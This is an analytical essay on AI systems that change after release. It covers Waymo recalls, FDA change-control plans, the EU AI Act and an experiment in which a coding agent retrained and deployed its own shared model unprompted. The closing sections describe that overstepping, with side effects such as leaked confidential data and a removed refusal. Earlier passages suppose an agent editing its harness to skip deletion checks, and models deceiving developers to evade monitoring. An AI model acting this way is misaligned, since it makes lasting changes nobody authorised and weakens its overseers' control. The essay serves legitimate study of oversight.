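### Most of the incidents came after the fix

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) is a blog post based on the document that opened the query. It quotes NHTSA as identifying "a large number of reported incidents", of which "a majority" happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, and the only figure made public is eight traffic citations from the Austin school district.

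Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin figure is not a count of failures since the fix, because it already appeared in the headline of CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* when Waymo announced the recall. By late January the Austin district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026), and the district's spokesperson said violations had continued after the recall and the update.

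The fix did not stop every Waymo from passing a school bus, and knowing that "a majority" of the incidents came after it is not enough to tell whether they became rarer. The first known event came eight weeks before the installation was finished, and the recall query came more than 50 weeks after. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate throughout, about 86% of them would have come after the fix. This estimate is rough because it ignores school holidays and because the period NHTSA's count covers is unknown.

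The fleet also grew. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that about 2,000 cars were driving two million miles a week. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 cars that December and 4,488 in November 2026, though the later figure includes a newer generation of its system. More people were also looking for violations. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and the publicity around NHTSA's investigation, which opened in October 2025, probably made people more likely to report incidents.

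A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these figures. None of the numbers in the table are Waymo's.

| Hypothetical figures | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 16 | 30 |
| Miles driven | 16 million | 150 million |
| Incidents per million miles | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Encounters with stopped school buses | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 encounters | 2.0 | 1.0 |

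Here 30 of the 46 incidents, or 65%, happen after the fix, yet the rate per mile falls by 80%.

The rate per encounter is more informative, and in this example it falls by only half. The rate per mile falls further because the cars drove a larger share of their later miles on freeways, during the summer holidays, or in other conditions where school buses are scarce. Those miles lower the rate per mile but provide no evidence about how the cars behave around school buses.

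Even a real fall by half might not mean the remedy is adequate. Waymo's fix targeted one fault, which should have almost disappeared. So NHTSA needs to know what caused each later incident as well as how many there were, and it has said the query will look at both.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows why the causes matter. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles.

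In this case the car stopped and set off again only after a person gave it the wrong answer. The incident would have happened even if the November fix had worked perfectly. That partly excuses the software, but not the service as a whole, since the children at the bus stop faced the same danger whoever made the mistake.

### Waymo's figures

In its reply to the recall query, quoted in Bot Mutiny, Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has "received no citations since March". In its recall report, the company had linked 12 citations to the original fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and reported no collisions. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Waymo said the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" when it announced the recall.

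Eight months without a citation is encouraging, even though that period includes the summer holidays. But it is weak evidence that the November fix in particular worked, because Waymo has released other software since then and its remote assistants may have had new instructions. Citations also undercount the behaviour. The car in the first known event, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, never received one.

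Waymo's general safety record is even less relevant. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the safety chief's claim that Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not affect that figure.

### Testing whether the fix worked

Waymo's records of the software version on each car could prove that the update was installed, but not that an updated car stays stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out. Engineers cannot determine that by reading a learned system's weights, so they have to test its behaviour.

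The easiest test is to replay recordings of the known incidents in simulation. The old software should drive off, which confirms that the simulation reproduces the fault, and the new software should wait. The new software must pass this test, but passing is weak evidence that the fix works, because the engineers probably used the same recordings to write it.

A harder test would use situations that the engineers had not seen while writing the fix. The bus could approach from a side street, or face the car across a four-lane road while other drivers go past. Some runs should include the remote assistants, since the January incident depended on one. Others should check whether the fix has caused new faults. For example, a car that has become less likely to move out of the way might block an ambulance.

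Results from the road are the best evidence, if they cover every encounter with a stopped school bus, not only those that led to a citation. Waymo could identify these encounters from its cars' recordings, and school districts could check a sample against their bus cameras. The comparison should include the months before the August release, because Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars were already doing so. If the rate only returned to its earlier level, the fix reversed the increase from the August release but left an older problem in place.

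During the 12-day staged installation, some cars in the fleet had the correction and others did not, which allowed another comparison. But with fewer than two citations a week, citations alone would have been too rare to show a difference.

A clean record is also hard to interpret without the number of encounters it covers. If each encounter has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* encounters in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 encounters without a failure would support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about one in 1,000. Waymo's statement about citations doesn't include the number of encounters, so nobody outside the company can make this calculation.

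Waymo would have to repeat the tests for every release. Its cars receive the latest software as it comes out, and a change to another part of the system could bring the fault back, just as the August release introduced it.

### Taking the cars off the freeway

Waymo had no finished fix when it filed a recall on 19 November 2026 over closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that the interim remedy is to keep all 4,488 cars off freeways.

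An earlier software update had already failed to end this problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that 13 Waymos drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. Waymo suspended freeway driving and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new filing lists eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing's description of a 6 November update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

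Keeping the cars off freeways works whatever the cause of the fault. It is also easy to check, because anyone who sees a driverless Waymo on a freeway would know the restriction had failed. But the company loses part of its service, and passengers get slower trips on streets with their own hazards.

Narrower restrictions are less dependable. After the April incidents, Waymo let its cars return to freeways with better information about closures, and in May seven of them drove between cones into active construction. Koopman concludes that such restrictions are hard to get right because they depend on tracking hazards everywhere as they appear. Waymo had also tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after cars entered floodwater. NHTSA accepted this only as an interim measure and required an amended report describing the actual remedy.

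School districts in Austin and Atlanta also asked Waymo to stop offering rides while students were travelling to and from school. The January incident happened at 7:55 a.m., so Waymo's cars were still on the road at those times. Because that car had no passenger, a ban on rides would have kept it off the road only if the ban also covered empty cars.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues Waymo's permit, barred the company's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, eight days before the recall. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. It did not wait for a comparison of incident rates, which is defensible when the people at risk are road workers standing in a closed lane. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned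 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. Waymo had begun an earlier return to freeways on 25 June, and the recall report it filed a week later mentioned no outside approval. In California, it now needs the department to lift the restriction before it can return.

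## Law for AI systems that change after approval: medical devices and the EU AI Act

NHTSA examined the Tesla and Waymo fixes after the cars had received them. Under US medical device law, a manufacturer can have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a future change, and the test it must pass, before the change is made. Otherwise, the FDA generally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so a manufacturer that wanted to retrain an AI device every few months might have to apply each time.

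In December 2022 Congress let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. A change that follows the plan needs no further application if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. An FDA plan lists specific changes and the test for each, whereas under UN Regulation 156 an authority certifies a carmaker's general process for handling updates.

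### The three parts of a plan

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding, although the statute behind it is. It includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). FDA's December 2024 text of the same title works through one such scenario, about a hypothetical intensive care device that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when its model detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms.

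In the first part of the plan, the description of modifications, the manufacturer states what will change. Here the manufacturer would retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms while still catching unstable patients. The manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether people or software will apply the changes. FDA recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and all of them must keep the device within its intended use.

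The second part, the modification protocol, covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and the procedure for releasing the update. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance. For the monitor, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals.

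Comparing each version with the original device prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose the original detects 95% of unstable patients and the margin is two percentage points. Every later version must then detect at least 93%. If each version were compared only with the one before it, five updates could reduce detection to 85%.

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests deal with the risks. For example, extra data from one large hospital might make the monitor less reliable for patients elsewhere, so the manufacturer would need to test it on those patients too.

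FDA will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, though it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may alter. In principle, a device could retrain itself and install the result. It could not relax the criteria its updates must meet, because those criteria are in the plan, and changing the plan generally requires a new application to FDA.

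The provisions on rollback are weaker. The guidance lists many questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable". Other questions concern how users will see which version produced a result and how the manufacturer will track harm from each update.

### A change inside the plan and one outside it

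In FDA's first scenario, the manufacturer retrains the monitor and tests it as the protocol requires. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the label, tells users and records the change in its own quality system, but does not need to apply to FDA again.

In the second scenario, retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the new model can predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to submit a new application, even though the new ability may be an improvement. The caution makes sense, because a nurse who hears an alarm for a patient who still looks stable faces a different decision, and nobody has tested how often such an alarm would be right.

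A manufacturer can also depart from its plan by making an allowed change with a different method. In another of FDA's examples, the plan allows retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the basis for judging whether an answer is correct) from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application. A device that departs from its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction.

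FDA therefore knows the planned changes before release but does not approve each one as it is made. If the manufacturer later submits another application, it should summarise the changes it has already made, and FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. Until then, the details are in the manufacturer's records, which inspectors can examine.

### How often approved devices change

Few manufacturers have used this route. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they found a plan for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%. A list of changes was reported for 90% of those 43 devices and a protocol for 83%, but an impact assessment for only 72%. The researchers found that manufacturers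 with differing levels of experience could obtain a plan, but the researchers could not identify what was stopping the others.

This figure counts permissions to change, whether or not manufacturers used them. The latest count of actual retraining comes from an older study, *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which traced 416 devices through FDA approvals up to July 2023, just before the FDA authorised the first plan in the newer study. Manufacturers had reported updating 101 of the devices at least once, but had reported retraining only six on new data. The most common update, in 55 devices, added a new task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. The study could find only updates that went through a new FDA approval, so it missed any that manufacturers considered too minor to submit.

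Retraining is rare, which is not necessarily good for patients, because a fixed model can work badly in a hospital unlike the one that supplied its training data. Wu and colleagues tested this with models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They measured each model's AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray showing the condition a higher score than a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.645 at a Boston hospital. Retraining it on 5,000 of the Boston images raised its AUC there to 0.883, but its AUC on the NIH X-rays fell from 0.835 to 0.691.

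In all six pairings of hospitals, retraining raised the score at the new site, by 0.075 on average, and lowered it at the old one, by 0.176 on average. The researchers used a simple method that adjusted all the weights, and a more careful one might have preserved more of the performance at the old site. Still, a manufacturer that tested only at the hospital requesting the update would have seen the improvement there but not the decline at the other hospital.

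FDA's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on change plans for all medical devices, not just those with AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. In August, FDA also published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices by their competency, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Medical agents that improve themselves have yet to test these rules much. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls self-improvement an aspiration, not a solved problem.

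### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers AI systems in general, but most of its obligations apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually the company that develops it, must do a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight.

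Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user.

Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes. This resembles FDA's plan, but the Act does not divide the description into three parts or specify how to set a pass mark.

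A larger difference is who approves the change. FDA reviews every plan itself, whereas under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. After a substantial modification to a hiring agent, the provider would have to repeat its own assessment, but no authority or independent tester would have to accept the result. For many medical devices, an independent body does take part in the assessment.

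The Act builds on an older test in the European Commission's *Blue Guide*, a 2022 handbook on EU product rules. It treats a product as substantially modified by a software change when three conditions are all met:

- the update changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased because of the update
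- someone then makes the product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that

The two tests can give different results. Under the *Blue Guide*, the hazard has to change or the risk has to rise, whereas under the AI Act an unplanned change of purpose is enough. The *Blue Guide* is not binding, but it may help interpret the word "affected" in the Act, which is unclear when retraining makes a system more accurate. On a broad reading, this retraining affects compliance because accuracy is one of the requirements, while on a narrower reading a change affects compliance only when it puts compliance in doubt. The *Blue Guide*'s condition about risk favours the narrower reading. One of the Act's recitals favours the broader one, since it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example.

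These rules have little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI features meant only for convenience or efficiency.

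Systems already on the market when the EU AI Act's rules begin to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A recital equates a significant design change with a substantial modification. An agent that rewrote itself in 2028 could therefore bring an exempt system under the Act without anyone at the company deciding to do so.

### Three changes to a hiring agent

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by what they do and for whom. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a coding agent normally is not. Suppose a software company sells employers a hiring agent that can change itself. The table applies the definition to three kinds of change.

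| Change | Probably not substantial | Probably substantial if unplanned |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Present the ranking as a table | Rank applicants lower if they have gaps in their employment |
| New tool | Convert time zones when scheduling interviews | Search applicants' social media, or send rejections without a recruiter's approval |
| Retrained weights | Retrain monthly within limits that the provider documented in advance | Retrain on recruiters' past decisions with no documented limits |

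The instruction about employment gaps could be a single line of text that the agent added after noticing that recruiters tend to reject applicants with gaps. The agent's purpose is still to rank applicants, but the instruction could disadvantage people who took parental leave. The instruction therefore affects compliance, because the provider has to identify and manage risks to fundamental rights.

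A social media search gives the agent information that nobody considered in the original assessment. It also creates a security problem, because an applicant could hide instructions to the agent on a web page. The email tool lets the agent send rejections by itself, so recruiters no longer check its recommendations before they take effect, which undermines human oversight. The system's purpose has arguably also changed from advising recruiters to deciding for them.

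Retraining is the hardest change to judge, because only testing can show whether the agent now treats women or older applicants differently. It also fits the exception best, since a provider can specify in advance which data it will use, how accurate the new model must be and how far results may differ between groups. If the retrained model stays within those limits, the provider doesn't need to repeat the whole assessment.

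It is less clear whether new instructions and tools qualify for the exception, which covers systems that "continue to learn". Nannini and colleagues consider an agent that accumulates memories to show "adaptiveness after deployment", a phrase in the Act's definition of an AI system. On that view, an agent that writes itself new instructions from experience is arguably learning too. Installing a tool is harder to describe as learning. But the Act's basic definition of a substantial modification excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in its first assessment, so a provider could avoid needing the exception by listing the permitted tools there.

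The Act requires a provider to describe planned changes in detail and explain how the system will remain compliant, but it sets no minimum level of detail. A provider might write that its agent "may revise its instructions and tools as needed". The better reading is that this does not count as foreseeing every later revision, because the provider cannot describe a change it has not thought of or explain how the system would remain compliant after it. Otherwise, the duty to reassess would disappear for the systems that change most. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on changes in their behaviour while running.

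An agent might also change gradually, making 300 small edits in a year, none substantial by itself, and end up ranking people quite differently. The definition refers to "a change", so it is uncertain whether an authority would judge the edits one at a time or together. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, trace such problems to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, the provider of a high-risk agent must either keep records detailed enough to compare the current version with the one it assessed, or prevent the agent from changing itself.

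Changes below the legal threshold can still matter to users. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that many retrainings and dependency updates alter a system's outputs without requiring a new assessment. A recruiter who has learned that a score of 70 means a strong candidate may keep relying on that after an update makes 70 an average score. Notifying her of every update would overwhelm her, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting notification thresholds in advance and telling her only about changes large enough to affect how far she should trust the system.

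### Who is responsible for a change the agent made

Under the Act, a provider is a person, company, public authority or other body. An agent therefore cannot be a provider, and legal responsibility for its change has to fall on one of the organisations around it. Under Article 25, a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk. The original provider then loses that status for the modified system but must still cooperate and supply information.

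This works if a person decides on the change. An employer that tells its hiring agent to start searching social media has made the modification and should take over the provider's duties, including the new assessment. If the agent adds the search by itself under the vendor's default settings, the vendor has a weak case that the employer made the change, because the vendor designed the agent to modify itself. The vendor is also better placed to test the result.

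The law is unclear for cases that fall between these. For example, the employer may have switched on an optional self-modification setting that the vendor's instructions warned against using for recruitment. Arguably, the employer made every later change, because it ignored the instructions and gave the agent permission. But it did not choose the social media search and may not know about it, so it would be responsible for assessing a change it may never have seen. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act relies on a clear division of roles between human actors, and that with agents, model companies, system providers and deployers know even less about one another's work.

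The model inside the agent often comes from another company. Nannini and colleagues stress that the general-purpose model and the agent are then regulated as two separate things, possibly with different providers. If the model company releases a new version and the hiring agent starts using it, the vendor remains responsible for the agent even though it did not make the change. A vendor that retrains the model rarely becomes the model's provider as well. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, that happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

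A separate law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for harm caused by products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. According to one of its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. That makes it difficult for a vendor to blame its agent. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not compensate someone who lost the chance of a job because of the line about employment gaps.

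### What authorities learn after release

Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime by collecting and analysing performance data, including data from deployers, under a documented plan. The systems must also keep automatic logs, which should help identify events that could lead to a substantial modification. Authorities can demand the logs and technical documentation, but providers do not routinely submit them. These documents are therefore more like the records under Regulation 156 than the filings under China's vehicle rules.

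Providers contact an authority unprompted mainly when something has gone wrong. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include grave harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring agent could qualify. The duty to report begins when the provider establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

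Article 73 also forbids the provider, while it investigates, from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. With ordinary software, engineers can comply by holding off on changes, but a self-modifying agent might overwrite the evidence on its own. The provider would therefore need to be able to freeze the agent and preserve a copy of its instructions, memory, tools and weights.

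California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates the models on which AI systems are built. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

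SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. This at least lets outsiders compare the developer's rule with its conduct. But like a carmaker that classifies its own updates, a developer can set the threshold high, and it does not have to publish a list of the changes that fell below it.

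Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of incident that comes close to self-modification is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that quietly loosened the permission rules on one customer's computer would probably not meet that description. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These could cover a model that helps to retrain its successor, but they do not record each change.

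### Changes that none of these duties reveals

Several kinds of change could therefore happen without any authority finding out, unless it already had a reason to look.

A coding agent might edit its harness so that it no longer asks before deleting files. Such an agent is not normally a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, so the Act's duties on modification and monitoring do not apply. The model has not changed, so SB 53 does not require a new report, and the company using the agent is not a frontier developer anyway. If the agent deletes nothing important, there is no incident to report either.

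The provider of a high-risk system might wrongly decide that a change is not substantial. The hiring agent's new line about employment gaps would then be recorded, at best, only in the provider's own files. Incident reporting is unlikely to correct the mistake, because an applicant who falls from tenth place to fortieth gets the usual rejection email and cannot know that the ranking changed. The employer sees a plausible shortlist and has no reason to complain.

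A temporary change may be impossible to reconstruct. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months. If the agent added the line in January and removed it in March, and a rejected applicant complained in December, the provider and deployer could lawfully have deleted the logs from January through March. An inspector who then examined the agent would find the approved instructions in place.

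## An experiment in which a coding agent replaced its own model

In September 2026, a security laboratory called Irregular published an experiment in which a coding agent changed its own weights, a deeper layer than its instructions. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an agent with an ordinary maintenance job, correcting wrong answers from a piece of software. Nobody had told the agent to train, alter or deploy a model, but it retrained the model behind the software and put the new version into service. The same model powered the agent, so later copies of the agent would run on the new version too.

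### One model in two roles

The developer of an open-weights model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. Companies increasingly host such models themselves to save money, protect their data and keep control of their operations, according to Irregular. A company that runs one capable model has good reason to use it for several jobs.

Irregular built a system that used one model for two jobs. One instance, or running copy, powered a coding agent that did standard software engineering, and another powered the application the agent was responsible for maintaining. Both loaded their weights from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

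The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up. For the request "in table rows add rating minus 1.09 as a new column", the correct translation was:

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

The first part names the table, and the second creates a column holding the result of the subtraction.

Because kelp is fictional, the model should not have seen it in its original training. The application scored 0% on a held-out set of kelp queries (examples reserved for measuring performance), so any later success had to come from something the agent had changed.

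Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. The agent could use:

- the application's code
- local evaluation tools, for testing whether the answers were right
- training utilities
- the model's weights
- the deployment path, the route by which a new version goes into service

The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem. It fine-tuned the model, training the existing weights further on new examples, and replaced the old version with the result. It could instead have tried to solve the problem in the software around the model, for example by adding kelp's rules and some worked examples to the instructions sent with each request.

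The agent's diagnosis was reasonable, since the model lacked knowledge of kelp. The agent was repairing the translator, and the repair became self-modification because the translator and the agent shared a checkpoint. If each had loaded its own checkpoint, the same decision would have changed only the translator. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent wanted to change itself.

A running instance normally keeps the weights it loaded when it started, so the replacement takes effect the next time someone starts the agent. If a manager later asked the coding agent to check whether the repair had caused any problems, the retrained model would do the checking.

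### Proposing a replacement and completing one

Whether an agent chose to change the model depended strongly on how capable the agent was and on its environment. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application.

Access could encourage retraining both by making it possible and by serving as a hint, because an agent that finds training scripts beside the code may assume that its employer expects it to use them. Hints cannot fully explain the behavior, since Irregular found that capable models proposed fine-tuning even when neither the task nor the repository (the project's files) suggested it. Training is a standard way to improve a model, so a capable coding model can be expected to know about it.

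The effect of an obvious application fix is encouraging, since most faults in ordinary software have one. But it is a weak basis for security, because the fix has to be obvious to the agent, and the company may have called in the agent because nobody could find a fix.

The agent was less reliable at completing the full replacement than at proposing it. This is unsurprising, because after proposing a replacement, the agent still has to prepare training examples, run the training without errors, save the result in a form the server accepts, check that it works and switch the service over. If each of these five steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, the whole series would succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Raising each step to 98% would raise the total to about 90%. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show why a company should not rely on an agent's mistakes to protect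 it, since a modest improvement at each step can make a replacement that often fails usually work.

A failed attempt can also cause harm. An agent that trains a poor model and deploys it leaves every user of that model worse off.

Proposals do no damage on their own, and they can be useful. If an agent reports that "the model does not know kelp, and fine-tuning would probably fix this," its employer can check what else uses the model before deciding. The danger comes when the agent can replace the model without waiting for that decision.

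Removing the training tools would make that harder, but it may not be enough. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments that gave models access to their own weights. An open model with 27 billion weights improved itself by editing them directly, without any training. Smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. As in Irregular's experiment, only the more capable models could make such changes. If a company deletes its training scripts but leaves the weights open to editing, a model could still change itself by editing them, and this may become easier as models improve.

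### How separate permissions produced an unapproved change

Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one may each be legitimate engineering work, but together they can produce a lasting change that nobody authorised in its own right. A company could easily grant the necessary permissions one at a time, each for a good reason.

| Permission | Why a company might grant it | What it contributes to the replacement |
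|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | To investigate why the model gives wrong answers | A model to change |
| Use of training tools | To try out improvements on a test copy | A way to change it |
| Use of the deployment path | To get small bug fixes to users quickly | A way to put the changed model into service |

Suppose one administrator grants the first permission in March, another grants the second in May, and the third has been in place since the company started using the agent. In September a manager asks the agent to fix the kelp translator. Neither administrator decided that the agent could replace the company's model, and the manager only wanted the translator fixed. Yet the agent can replace the model without breaking any access rule.

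A permission system that checks one action at a time would not catch the agent replacing its own model, because the agent is allowed to read the file, run the tool and release a version through the channel it uses. To detect the combined effect, the system would need information showing that the file going into service is a new model and that other software depends on it.

The manager's permission to repair the translator did not imply permission to change other systems. Her request concerned one application, but the replacement also altered the coding agent, and in a larger company it might have altered a customer service assistant and a document search tool as well. There is a fair defence of the agent's choice of method, since the manager asked for correct answers without restricting how to get them. A human engineer with the same access might also have retrained the model, and retraining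 might even have been the best repair.

In the similar case of the Wrangler recall, FCA US changed the telematics software and some cars lost drive power. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to identify the systems an update could affect before they release it. A comparable rule here would have required someone to list everything that loaded the shared checkpoint, and even a short list would have shown that the agent was about to change itself.

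A shared model could also create legal obligations that nobody notices. Suppose a company's model translates kelp and also ranks job applicants. If retraining it for kelp changes how it ranks people, the company may have made a substantial modification to a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, even though nobody working on recruitment changed anything. Any record of the change would be filed as a repair to a database tool.

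### Lasting side effects

Correcting the application's code would have changed only the application. Retraining adjusts weights that the model uses for many tasks, so it can change behaviour unrelated to the repair. The chest X-ray models that improved at one hospital and got worse at another are a medical example.

Irregular demonstrated two side effects of retraining. The retrained model could retain sensitive information and repeat it later, even when it could no longer read the source. Retraining by an agent also removed the model's learned refusal of a certain kind of request. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

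The first effect undermines ordinary access controls. A company can restrict a confidential file to five people, and its file server will block everyone else. But if the file's contents end up in the model's weights, someone without access to the file might get them from the translator. Deleting the file would not help, because the contents would remain in the weights.

Losing a refusal is harder to notice. People who use the translator for kelp queries would have no reason to make the kind of request the model used to decline, so they would see only that a useless tool now worked. The loss might be discovered only when someone made such a request through another service, whose operators might not know that their model had changed.

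These demonstrations show that a repair can have such side effects, but not that every repair does. A company could not rule them out from the kelp score, which could rise from 0% to 100% whether or not the model had memorised a confidential file. Irregular stresses that the full effects of training are hard to determine, so the agent that made the change could not have given a complete account of the change either.

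### What the experiment says about real deployments

Irregular built the environment, and several features of the environment favoured retraining. The application failed on every query, the cause was a gap in the model's knowledge, and the agent had everything it needed to fill that gap. In a typical maintenance job, an application might answer 85% of queries correctly and fail on the rest because of a badly written line of code. An agent there would have much less reason to blame the model.

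The experiment is good evidence that an agent can replace its own model during ordinary work without being told to. Irregular could also use it to compare how the agent behaved when it had access to different things. The experiment cannot show how often this happens in companies. That depends on how many companies use the same model for an agent and the software it maintains, and also let the agent both train and deploy models.

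Some parts of the set-up are realistic. Many companies have internal query languages or file formats that no public model has seen, so kelp is less unusual than it sounds. Managers also tend to describe the result they want and leave the method to whoever does the work. The least typical feature is probably that the agent could train a model and deploy it without restriction, though a small company in a hurry might well allow this.

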